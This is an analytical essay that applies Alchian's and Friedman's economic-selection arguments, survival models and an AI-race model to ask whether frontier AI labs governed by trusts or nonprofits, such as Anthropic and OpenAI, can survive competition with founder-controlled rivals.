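# Economic selection among organizational forms and the survival of checked AI lab governance

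## What a checked AI lab is, and what it means for one to survive

Frontier AI labs are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some have given a trust or a charity the power to choose most of their directors and, through them, to replace the chief executive. Others leave that power with a founder. Economists have long argued that competition removes firms whose rules make them slow or expensive to run. If this is true of AI labs, and if outside control slows a lab down or raises its expenses, then labs without such control should outgrow the rest until only they remain.

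Both conditions are open to doubt, but the second has some support from a company that would bear the cost. Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company also warned it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Lawyers include even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so these warnings show that a cost is possible but not how large it would be.

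A lab's handicap is the growth, speed or revenue it loses because of its checks. The handicap is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without its trust. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $2 trillion when trading opened on 19 November. Whatever the size of Anthropic's handicap, it has not so far cut the company off from capital.

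### The terms

An organizational form is the set of rules that determines who owns a firm's profits, who makes its decisions, and who can overrule them. Two labs could sell the same chatbot to the same customers and still differ in form.

A checked lab is an AI developer in which someone other than its founders and chief executive has formal power to refuse their decisions or replace them, for the sake of a stated mission. An advisory council that management usually heeds is not a check, because management is free to ignore it. A founder-controlled lab is an AI developer in which nobody can outvote the founder or chief executive or remove them against their will. A start-up whose investors can dismiss the founder fits neither definition if the investors act only for their own returns.

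A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, the stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. PBC status alone does not make a lab checked, because it does not determine who picks the directors, and a founder with most of the votes can pick all of them.

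Two other devices change who picks the directors. One is a purpose trust, which holds property for an aim rather than for particular people, as an ordinary trust does. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of stock that pays nothing and carries one important right, to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

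A company is under nonprofit control when a charity has the deciding votes. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation under a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that a special share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. Its 26% stake in the company is separate, so the Foundation could sell all of it and still choose the directors. Bracy belongs to a coalition that is pressing regulators over OpenAI's structure, so she is not neutral, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, agrees that the Foundation remains in control.

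### Who controls the main labs

In an American corporation the stockholders normally elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Most of what matters about a lab's form therefore depends on who elects its directors. The position in late November 2026 was as follows.

| Lab | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; stockholders elect three, in a vote where the founders hold a majority | The board; the trust can act only through the directors it elects |
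| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, almost entirely | Presumably the board, under the usual corporate rule; not confirmed |
| Google DeepMind (part of Google) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Meta | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| xAI (within SpaceX) | Not confirmed; Elon Musk's power is concentrated | Not confirmed |

Anthropic meets the definition of a checked lab, though the check may be limited. To remove Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the trust would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him. Amodei does not hold the founders' majority among stockholders alone. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that it belongs to seven people jointly and that any four of them can direct it. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the check binds the chief executive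 and the founders acting alone, but not the founders and employees acting together.

OpenAI qualifies more simply, since the Foundation picks the board and has a legal duty to put its mission ahead of the share price.

The other three labs are harder to place. The Future of Life Institute describes Google DeepMind and Meta only as for-profit companies, which is compatible with either form. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have long given their founders shares with extra votes. Those shares would make both companies founder-controlled if they still carry a majority of the votes and no other rule limits them. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's recent share listing concentrated power with Musk, its chief executive, which strongly suggests founder control but doesn't establish how many votes he holds. None of the three labs is known to have a trust, charity or similar body that could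 replace management for the sake of a mission, so this report uses them as the unchecked comparison, though on weaker evidence.

### Protecting investors and protecting a mission

Many companies have strong checks and no public mission. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the usual arrangement in start-ups that raise venture capital. Because these firms are young and risky, investors insist on board seats and on preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. Together, the investors often hold most of the votes. Control of the board gives them a say in hiring and firing senior managers, in the budget, and in whether to sell the company. At NetScaler, which Fan and Nguyen cite, one venture firm eventually secured 60% of the company and the founder ended up with 3%.

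A check of this kind protects investors by letting them stop managers from wasting their money. A mission-protecting check lets someone stop managers from making money in ways that damage the mission. The same directors can often do both jobs, since a dishonest chief executive is bad for everybody. The jobs differ when a lab has a profitable model that may be dangerous to release, because a director representing investors has reason to ask how much money a delay would lose, while a director protecting the mission is responsible for asking whether the lab should release the model at all.

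A firm can have either check without the other, and Anthropic has recently gone from having both to having mainly one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the seven-seat board that the company had before its listing. Holders of common shares elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the remaining four seats, one of them vacant. Since the listing, outside investors have been unable to fill any seat by their own votes, because the founders' majority decides the three seats that do not belong to the trust.

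The mission check helped weaken an investor check. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

This distinction limits what one can learn from ordinary companies. Investors who supervise managers are usually trying to raise profits, so there is little reason to expect competition to eliminate their checks. The success of firms with vigilant investor boards is therefore no evidence that oversight by a trust or charity leaves a lab's growth unharmed.

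### How a check disappears

A check can disappear because the lab does. The lab may run out of money, fall so far behind that it no longer trains frontier models, or sell itself to a company with other rules. Its legal entity might well outlast its business. OpenAI came close to this in November 2023, after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft announced a new research group under Altman, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to join it, as Fan and Nguyen recount. If they had gone, the nonprofit's board would have kept all its powers over a company with almost no employees.

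A lab can also convert, meaning change its own rules, without losing in the market. A growing lab may do so because new investors are eager to come in and want different terms. OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end its charity's control but dropped the plan the following May under outside pressure. xAI went through with a smaller change. It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024 by amending its charter. This is a weak example of a lost check, because xAI gave up a duty on its directors rather than an overseer. It does show how quietly a lab can change its form. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still claiming benefit corporation status in court a year later.

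The loss of a check is hardest to detect when the lab's documents don't change. The overseers keep their powers, but those powers stop affecting decisions. This may happen because the overseers learn of plans too late, have come to agree with management on everything, or expect to lose any open fight. OpenAI's board did fight openly, using its formal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. That power was not enough to keep him out, and on 22 November he was back in the job under a new board.

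It is unclear how far that episode generalizes. According to Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's president, only one member of the management team knew of the dismissal in advance. A board that had prepared its staff and investors might have fared better.

This loss can also happen slowly, without a fight. Newmoney's Greek-language article *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic lists competitive pressure, the departure of senior people and very rapid growth among the things that could pull it from its mission. In thezvi's reading of the filing, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Trustees could find each such concession reasonable, approve them all, and end up overseeing a lab that behaves much like its rivals.

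### What would count as survival

"Survival" can therefore refer to the lab, to the form or to the working check, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The evidence for whether a lab is surviving is commercial and fairly easy to find. It includes whether the lab still trains frontier models and can pay for the next one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, and it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These figures show that the lab is surviving, but not whether its trustees have influenced any of its decisions.

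The form survives if checked labs keep their place among frontier developers. Charters and share registers are better evidence of whether a lab is checked than the company's description of itself, which can be out of date, as xAI's case shows. One can measure survival by counting checked labs or by weighting them by revenue or computing power. The rules new labs adopt also matter, because a form can outlive all the firms that first used it.

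The mix of organizational forms can change through selection, when firms of some forms grow or survive better than firms of others. It can also change through conversion, when a firm switches form, even if no firm has lost to another. The table has only two confirmed checked labs, so a single charter amendment could halve their number, but that would not be evidence of market selection against them.

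Evidence that a check works has to come from decisions. The clearest evidence would be a case in which the overseers refused something profitable that management wanted, and the refusal held. Records showing that management dropped a plan because it expected a refusal would be nearly as strong. Restraint by itself is not enough evidence. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, and has chosen not to build image and video generators, but founders who worry about safety might have done both without a trust overseeing them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Their influence therefore has to pass mainly through the directors they choose.

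An absence of refusals is just as ambiguous, since managers who respect a check will rarely provoke its use. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, has asked whether Anthropic's trust really elects a majority of the board as the company promised, and answers "Kinda". Directors whom the trust appointed have been a majority since April 2026, but whether the check works depends on what they do when safety and revenue conflict, and boards seldom publish their disagreements.

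## Alchian's argument that competition selects firms

Armen Alchian's short 1950 paper, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave the idea that competition removes badly organized firms much of its standing in economics. Alchian argued that an economist can predict which kinds of firm will come to dominate an industry even if nobody running a firm knows what works. He did not discuss trusts or charities, and most of his examples concern prices, wages and hiring. But he meant the argument to cover patterns of "behavior and organization", so it applies to rules about who can overrule a chief executive as well as to how a firm sets prices.

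### Why firms cannot aim at maximum profit

Textbooks of the period assumed that a firm chooses whichever action brings the most profit. Alchian thought that maximizing profit has no meaning under uncertainty, an idea he credited to the economist Gerhard Tintner. People cannot foresee events, and many business problems have too many variables for anyone to solve. Each action therefore has a range of possible profits, some more likely than others, and the ranges of different actions overlap.

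Suppose that an AI lab can spend its budget on one huge training run or on several small ones. The huge run would earn more on average, but it is riskier and could ruin the company. Asking which option maximizes profit makes no sense, because each has many possible profits and nobody knows which will occur. The managers can still prefer one gamble to the other, but wanting a profit does not settle which. Alchian thought that telling them to pick the higher average would not help, because that ignores the spread of outcomes, which is the whole difficulty. They may learn afterwards which option would have earned more, but too late to help them choose.

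Alchian's criterion for survival is a realized profit above zero, whether the managers were clever or lucky, and even if they wanted something other than money. A founder who sets up a trust out of conscience therefore faces the same test as one who does it to impress customers.

The standard is also relative, because a firm makes profits by being better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. So a checked lab does not have to match an ideal lab that wastes nothing. If its trustees delay a model by two months, and a rival loses two months to a quarrel among its executives, neither has gained on the other.

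### The travellers leaving Chicago

To see how much selection can do on its own, Alchian began with a case in which nobody has any foresight. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be there, although no traveller knew this and none changed course. An observer who met the remaining drivers might call them wise. If somebody then moves the gasoline to another road, the travellers stranded on that road can drive on, and the pattern of traffic changes, again without anyone changing their route.

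The example shows that a population can come to fit its surroundings without any member adapting. Alchian made the same point about businesses. He imagined that wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used little labour would still have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry's average ratio of labour to capital would fall. Likewise, trusts would become rare among AI labs if labs with trusts ran out of money more often than labs without them, even if no founder abolished one.

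### Borel's coin-tossers

Even a firm that lasts for a century may have survived by luck. Alchian supported this point with a calculation by the French mathematician Émile Borel. In it, two million Parisians form pairs, and each pair tosses a coin once a second for eight hours a day. A pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. After ten years, about a hundred of the million pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

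The number of remaining pairs falls this slowly because the chance that a pair has never been level is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses. After a hundred times as many years, about a tenth as many pairs remain. In each of them, one player has been ahead the whole time and would look like a master to anyone who didn't know how many people started.

The example of the travellers shows that a population can be orderly even when luck determines how individuals fare. A long run of success does not prove merit, as the example of the Parisians shows. Alchian concluded that we can infer nothing from a firm's long life unless we know how many firms began and how large, risky and frequent their bets were.

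### Imitation, innovation and positive profits

Alchian first showed that economists can make predictions without assuming that businessmen have foresight. He did not believe that businessmen act at random, however, so he then added some foresight to his account. People who cannot calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how an industry gets its conventional markups and accounting ratios. Copying also protects them from blame, since a departure from custom looks inexcusable if it fails. Some firms copy badly, do something new by accident and succeed partly because of the mistake. Other firms then copy them.

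Firms also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this leads them to the best position available. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, a firm also cannot tell whether a better result this year came from what it tried.

Alchian drew an analogy between these habits and biological evolution, in which imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. How common an organizational form is depends on both how likely someone is to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. Trusts that elect a lab's board could be rare because they fail or because few founders want one, and we cannot determine which by counting existing labs.

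### Friedman's stronger claim

Three years later Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), used selection to defend the assumption that Alchian had given up. He argued that firms that maximize their returns expand while others lose resources, so economists may treat the survivors as if they had calculated the best course. It did not matter to him that businessmen deny making such calculations, because he thought asking them was about as useful as asking octogenarians to explain their long lives.

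Alchian's survivor is better than its rivals, while Friedman's behaves as though it could not do better. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that selection can work only on behaviour that some firm already shows. If no firm maximizes profits, competition cannot pick out one that does. They also describe an intermediate view held by Stephen Enke, Alchian's colleague, who thought that active competition would in the long run leave only firms that had optimized almost or completely. (Later economists built models in which even firms that maximize expected profit can go bankrupt.)

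Friedman's view implies that a lab whose checks cost more than they bring in will eventually fail, however small the loss. Under Alchian's view, the lab will fail only if some rival avoids that loss and has no comparable weakness. Alchian's view is safer to apply to AI labs because it does not assume that anyone has found the best way to run one.

Friedman left room for exceptions. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary logics of strategy and organization quotes his remark that a firm which fails to maximize can survive "only by the addition of resources from outside". Such help is unusual in most industries, but frontier labs have depended on investors or parent companies from the start. Friedman also wished for a more general theory that could handle industries in which "fewness of numbers" makes an essential difference. He would treat cigarette makers as perfect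 competitors when predicting the effect of a tax, but not when explaining how they had behaved under wartime price controls. By his own standard, the argument should be applied to an industry only if it predicts well there.

### Penrose on purpose, Winter on persistence

The economist Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the biological analogy in 1952. In *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, Levallois sets out her case. An analogy can explain something only if the things compared have enough in common, and Penrose thought firms and organisms do not, because people run firms with purposes in mind. She also feared the analogy's political effect. Leaving the growth of firms to laws of nature, she wrote, "diverts attention from the importance of human decisions and motives", as well as from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she quoted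 the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business merely a survival of the fittest and compared it to sacrificing early buds for one splendid rose.

Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on biology. He said he had added the comparison because readers of an early draft thought it would help. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, suspects that this reply was partly an easy way out, but his own history of Alchian's paper largely supports it. He traces the paper's logic to statistics and to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how a gas behaves without following each molecule.

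The reply answers the complaint that firms are not organisms, since the examples of the travellers and the coin-tossers don't depend on biology. It is less convincing about purpose, because the travellers in Alchian's example cannot move the gasoline, whereas founders, investors and lawmakers can change what makes a lab profitable, and may do so because they see where competition is leading. Penrose softened in later life and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion, but her worry about false inevitability still applies to AI labs. A founder who wants to get rid of a trust could justify this by claiming that the market would have removed it anyway.

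Sidney Winter's objection was more technical, and it weakens Friedman's argument more than Alchian's. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what selection needs to work. Friedman had allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit, chance or anything else. But suppose a firm sets its prices by tossing a coin, happens to do well, and spends the profit on a second factory. Next year it tosses the coin again for both factories, and it is no more likely than before to get the price right. The firm has grown, but good pricing will spread only if the firm keeps doing whatever made it successful or others copy it.

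In later work, Winter tried to identify what persists. In *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (1968), he characterized a firm by features such as its routines, assets and recent history. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, simulated industries in which firms have decision rules and search for new ones, and in which the most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, returned to Winter's critique of Friedman and extended it by questioning what it means for a firm to maximize at all.

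In principle, organizational forms meet Winter's requirement better than most business habits do. A written charter binds the firm until someone with the authority to amend it does so. Persistence matters more here than copying, because a lab that triples in size gives its form more weight in the industry even if nobody imitates it.

### The premises

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) examines biologists' standard list of three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents pass their fitness on to their offspring. Godfrey-Smith notes that the third condition is stricter than necessary, since it can be enough for offspring to inherit the trait without inheriting success. Similarly, a checked lab doesn't need to do well every year for selection to act on its form, but it does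 need to remain checked.

For firms the list needs two additions, because luck averages out only in large numbers and because somebody may move the gasoline. Alchian's argument predicts a change in the mix of organizational forms if the following hold:

1. Variety: firms with different forms compete at the same time.
2. Persistence: a firm keeps its form as it grows, or other firms copy it.
3. Differential growth: some firms grow faster than others because of their form.
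4. Numbers and time: enough firms compete for long enough that luck averages out.
5. Stability: a form that pays now will go on paying.

### How far frontier labs satisfy them

Two of the five main labs are checked, one by a trust and the other by a charity, so there is some variety. But Alchian's example had enough travellers to try every road. He remarked that if enough people bet at random on eight horse races, somebody will win all eight. With only five bettors, probably nobody would. The labs have tried two designs of outside control, and the best design may be one that nobody has used. Even if both clearly lost, that would be evidence against those two designs more than against checks in general.

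AI labs often change their organizational form, despite their written charters. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a subsidiary with capped returns for investors in 2019, before it took its present form. xAI was briefly a benefit corporation, and votes shifted at Anthropic's listing. Because existing labs change form this often, one cannot credit a decade of growth to any single form.

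The labs grow at different rates, but nobody has established that their organizational forms are the cause. Blume and Easley describe two ways losses can remove a firm. It may use up its retained earnings, meaning the profits it has kept in the business, or it may fail to raise capital. Neither is likely to happen soon to a lab with a rich parent company, or to Anthropic with its large cash reserves. As long as outside investors fund a lab, its survival depends on what they expect it to earn. Alchian's argument was attractive because realized profits do not depend on anybody's forecast, but relying on investors makes forecasts matter again.

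The labs also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of checks. The three unchecked labs, Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI, are all parts of larger companies with other businesses, while the two checked labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, stand alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI fell behind, comparing growth rates among the five would not show whether the cause was their overseers or the lack of a rich parent. The labs differ in age, products and leadership as well.

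Conditions have also changed. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a lab needed researchers and patient funders more than it needed customers. It now needs customers too, and far more money for computing. An organizational form that helped recruit idealistic researchers then might be a burden now, or it might reassure customers.

Blume and Easley stress that a firm's relative profitability can depend on how capital is spread across all the firms in a market. For example, some business customers might prefer an AI lab whose chief executive answers to an independent overseer. Those customers would be worth a great deal to the only checked lab, but much less to each of four checked labs. A checked lab may therefore have a niche, meaning that it gets customers, staff, permission or capital on better terms than its rivals, but this advantage shrinks as other labs adopt checks.

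### Why one lab's fate says little about its form

The case for selection among frontier labs is weakest on the requirement for numbers and time, as Borel's game shows. Suppose that a lab makes one bet a year that could decide its future, such as a new generation of models, and that each bet is a coin toss. After ten tosses, about one in four of Borel's pairs would still be playing. A lab could therefore last a decade at the frontier by luck, and most of the labs have existed in their present form for less than that. Alchian would also want to know how many labs began. A list of today's leading labs leaves out those that tried to reach the frontier and gave up, and a fair test would have to count them and find out how they were governed.

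Failures would be almost as hard to interpret. If one of the five main labs failed for reasons unrelated to its form, there would be a 40% chance that it was one of the two checked labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. If two failed for such reasons, there would be a 10% chance that they were both checked labs, so bad luck could eliminate both even if their checks did not put them at a disadvantage. Researchers commonly want that probability to be below 5% before they rule out chance, so even the loss of both checked labs and the survival of the other three would not meet their standard.

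Alchian was familiar with the problem of testing a claim on too few cases. Levallois recounts that Alchian's statistics teacher introduced the subject with the example of a lady who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Testing her claim takes a reasonable number of cups. There are only five labs, and they differ from one another in several ways, so nobody can run a comparable test on organizational forms.

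People who favour checks should be equally careful about treating a company's success as evidence that checks help. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, use Alchian to argue that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as conservatism and bureaucracy, may help by restraining people's biases. They treat the persistence of these features as strong evidence of their usefulness. That inference is reasonable for features that thousands of profitable firms have shared for decades. A trust might likewise save an AI lab from expensive mistakes, but Anthropic's high valuation is very weak evidence that it does, because Anthropic is one company with a few years of history and many other advantages.

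## How large a handicap has to be before it eliminates a lab

Checks can handicap a lab every year without eliminating it, since Alchian's test only requires the lab to do better than its actual rivals. How large a handicap it can survive depends largely on whether the checks slow its growth or only delay it.

### A slower lab and a later lab

Suppose two labs start at the same size, whether in revenue or computing power, and the checked lab's annual growth rate is lower by c. After t years, its size relative to its rival is e^(-ct), where e is about 2.718. If c is 0.05, the checked lab's relative size shrinks by about 5% a year, reaching half its rival's size in about 14 years and a tenth in about 46. If c is 0.5, these times are about 1.4 and 4.6 years.

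Given unlimited time, any positive c makes the checked lab negligible, which is why even a small loss is fatal in Friedman's view. Over a decade, luck can easily outweigh a small c. Suppose chance moves each lab's growth rate up or down by about 0.3 in a typical year. After ten years, the checked lab has a 35% chance of being the larger of the two if c is 0.05, but only about a one in 10,000 chance if c is 0.5.

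A delay works differently, because the relative gap it creates does not grow over time. Suppose a lab's trustees insist on extra tests that delay every model by two weeks, and the lab and its rival both grow at the same rate r. The checked lab is then always where its rival was two weeks ago, so its relative size is e^(-rd), where d is the delay in years. If both labs grow tenfold a year, r is about 2.3 and the checked lab stays about 8% smaller.

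Tenfold growth is a demanding assumption. If Anthropic's revenue grew for a year at its third-quarter pace, it would multiply by about 4.7. At that rate, a two-week delay would cost about 6% of revenue.

A fixed delay eliminates a lab only if the lab must be some minimum size relative to the leader to stay at the frontier. If a lab needs at least half the leader's computing power to train a competitive model, and both labs' computing power grows tenfold a year, it can run 3.6 months behind before it drops out. If a tenth is enough, it can run a full year behind. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, and a lab may lose its customers at a shorter delay than these figures suggest, since customers can buy whichever model is best today.

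### When a delay turns into slower growth

A lab that falls another two weeks behind its rival every year has, in effect, a lower growth rate. With tenfold growth, c is about 0.09 and the lab falls to half its rival's size in about eight years, whereas a single two-week delay would never reduce it that far.

A fixed delay can also leave a lab further behind when AI speeds up AI research. Labs use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so a lab's growth rate may rise as its models improve. Suppose two labs pass through the same stages two weeks apart. As growth speeds up, the leader grows more in those two weeks. The later lab is 16% smaller than the leader when growth is hundredfold a year, and 65% smaller when it is tenfold a month. At the faster rate, a lab that has to stay above half the leader's size can be delayed by only nine days.

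The later lab does worse still if the leader uses its two weeks to win customers, researchers or chips that the later lab would otherwise have had. It then no longer passes through the same stages as the leader. Imitation helps the later lab, because it can skip experiments that the leader has already shown to fail. If it copies quickly, its delay may shrink without anyone relaxing a check.

### Why the most profitable firms may fail first

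The calculations above treat growth as fairly smooth, but firms can also fail after a run of losses, and maximizing profit can make this more likely. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) tests Friedman's argument in a model where an entrepreneur raises money for a business with random earnings. Those earnings average m a year and have a variance of s, which measures how widely they vary. The entrepreneur can withdraw money for the investors and for himself, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

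Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of these withdrawals, discounted at the market rate of interest. They reject earnings as the measure because a firm that maximized discounted earnings would never pay anybody anything.

Every dollar that stays in the firm makes failure less likely, but this benefit shrinks as the reserve grows. Above a level that Dutta and Radner call b*, another dollar is worth more to the owners if the firm pays it out. A profit-maximizing firm therefore pays out nothing while its capital is below b*, and pays out any capital above b*. Because its capital never exceeds b*, a long enough run of losses can always use it up. The firm faces this risk repeatedly, so it almost surely fails eventually, and the average time until it fails is finite.

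A firm that withdraws less than it earns on average can survive forever. If it starts with capital y, has average yearly earnings m with variance s, and withdraws at a steady rate w below m, its chance of never failing is 1 − e^(-2(m-w)y/s). Suppose it keeps an average of $1 billion a year after withdrawals, and its yearly earnings typically land about $3.2 billion above or below their average (a variance of 10). Its chance of surviving forever is 63% if it starts with $5 billion, 86% with $10 billion, and 95% with $15 billion. If it withdraws its average earnings or more, the chance is zero.

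Dutta and Radner argue that a firm that holds back investors' money can still attract them, because investors compare what it offers with what they can get elsewhere. If a dollar invested elsewhere brings in payments worth $1.20 today, and a very productive firm could bring in $1.60, the entrepreneur can give up a quarter of that value for the firm's survival, or anything else he cares about, and still match what investors could get elsewhere. Only a firm whose best possible return just equals the market rate has to maximize profit to get funded.

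Exceptional firms have this freedom if productivity varies enough that few firms share the top position, or if the full cost of starting a firm can be recovered. New profit maximizers keep entering and failing, while some firms that don't maximize profit never fail. After many rounds of entry, almost no surviving firms maximize profit.

For a checked lab, the funding result matters more than the result about failure. It implies that a lab can bear a handicap about as large as its advantage over the least attractive firm that investors will still fund. A lab with an outstanding product can therefore stay funded even if its trustees put it at a large disadvantage, but an average lab may not be able to have trustees at all.

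### Where AI labs depart from the model

Dutta and Radner assume decreasing returns, which here means that an extra dollar in the firm adds less to its yearly earnings than the dollar would earn in interest elsewhere. They point out that the maximum profit is otherwise either infinite or zero. A lab that expects each larger training run to pay for itself several times over does not fit this assumption. It has no reason to pay anything out, so a lab that maximizes profit and a lab that wants to survive would both reinvest everything. There is then no basis for predicting that profit maximizers fail first, though there could be again if larger models stopped paying off.

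The model also assumes that refinancing is so expensive that a firm fails when it runs out of capital. Dutta and Radner argue that their result still holds if refinancing is possible but costs more after each crisis, since the owner will eventually prefer to scrap the firm. But Google and Meta can refinance their labs internally, so this assumption fits Anthropic and OpenAI better.

A checked lab also makes a different kind of sacrifice from Dutta and Radner's survivors, which give up payouts but keep the cash. When the lab refuses a profitable release, it never receives the cash, which lowers m and makes survival less likely. Its overseers could offset this by preventing expensive accidents, which would lower s. In the formula, a lab that loses 10% of its margin and 20% of its variance is more likely to survive than before. Good trustees could plausibly have this effect, but nobody has measured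 it.

The firms in the model compete for capital but not for customers. Dutta and Radner's preliminary work on competition for customers suggested that such competition guarantees neither the survival nor the failure of profit maximizers. They also cite a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to outnumber the rest, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. In an AI industry like that, most labs could be checked while a few unchecked labs did most of the frontier training.

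### Growth rates and average returns

The formal results that Blume and Easley survey also depend heavily on the models' assumptions. Nelson and Winter's simulated industries favoured profit maximizers partly because prices were fixed and every firm had access to the same technology, so one type of firm was best under all conditions. When Blume and Easley let prices respond to the mix of firms, inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones.

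Their results on capital markets are harsher. If investors have correct beliefs and can trade claims on every possible event, they never fund a firm that fails to maximize profit, so selection eliminates it before it opens. If some investors are mistaken, the firm can get money from them, but its survival then depends on theirs. Dutta and Radner's exceptional firms avoid this problem because they pay investors the going rate and give up only profit that the entrepreneur would have kept.

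Blume and Easley also found that markets can select for growth rather than for average return. In one of their models, if one investor's share of total wealth has a higher expected growth rate than anyone else's, that investor eventually owns everything. A bet that is equally likely to raise your wealth by 50% or cut it by 40% gains 5% on average, but a win and a loss together leave you with 90% of what you started with. Somebody who keeps staking everything on this bet will almost certainly be ruined.

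A lab that risks the whole company on each new model is in a similar position. Trustees who forbid such bets may lower the lab's average return and still raise its long-run growth. The growth handicap c should therefore account for the collapses that checks prevent. An estimate based on a few years without a collapse will overstate it.

### A race with one winner

In Dutta and Radner's model, many firms can survive side by side. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a harsher competition, which ends when the first team builds a very powerful AI and wins.

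Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

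Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses the safety level s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en. Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win, but it also adds risk in races the team would have won anyway. With more teams, each team has fewer such races, so the added risk deters it less.

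Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity always makes a disaster more likely. Extra teams usually do too, but they can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close, cut their precautions. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a lab far ahead of its rivals can be more careful than one barely ahead.

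In this model every team chooses its own safety level, but a check may take that choice away. Suppose two teams do not know their capabilities, and μ and e both equal 1. In equilibrium each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins half the time, so each has a 25% chance of building a successful AI. Now suppose one team has to take every precaution and the other knows this. The free team's best choice rises to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to stay competitive. The bound team wins only a third of the races, but its AI always succeeds when it wins, so its chance of building a successful AI rises to 33%. The overall chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

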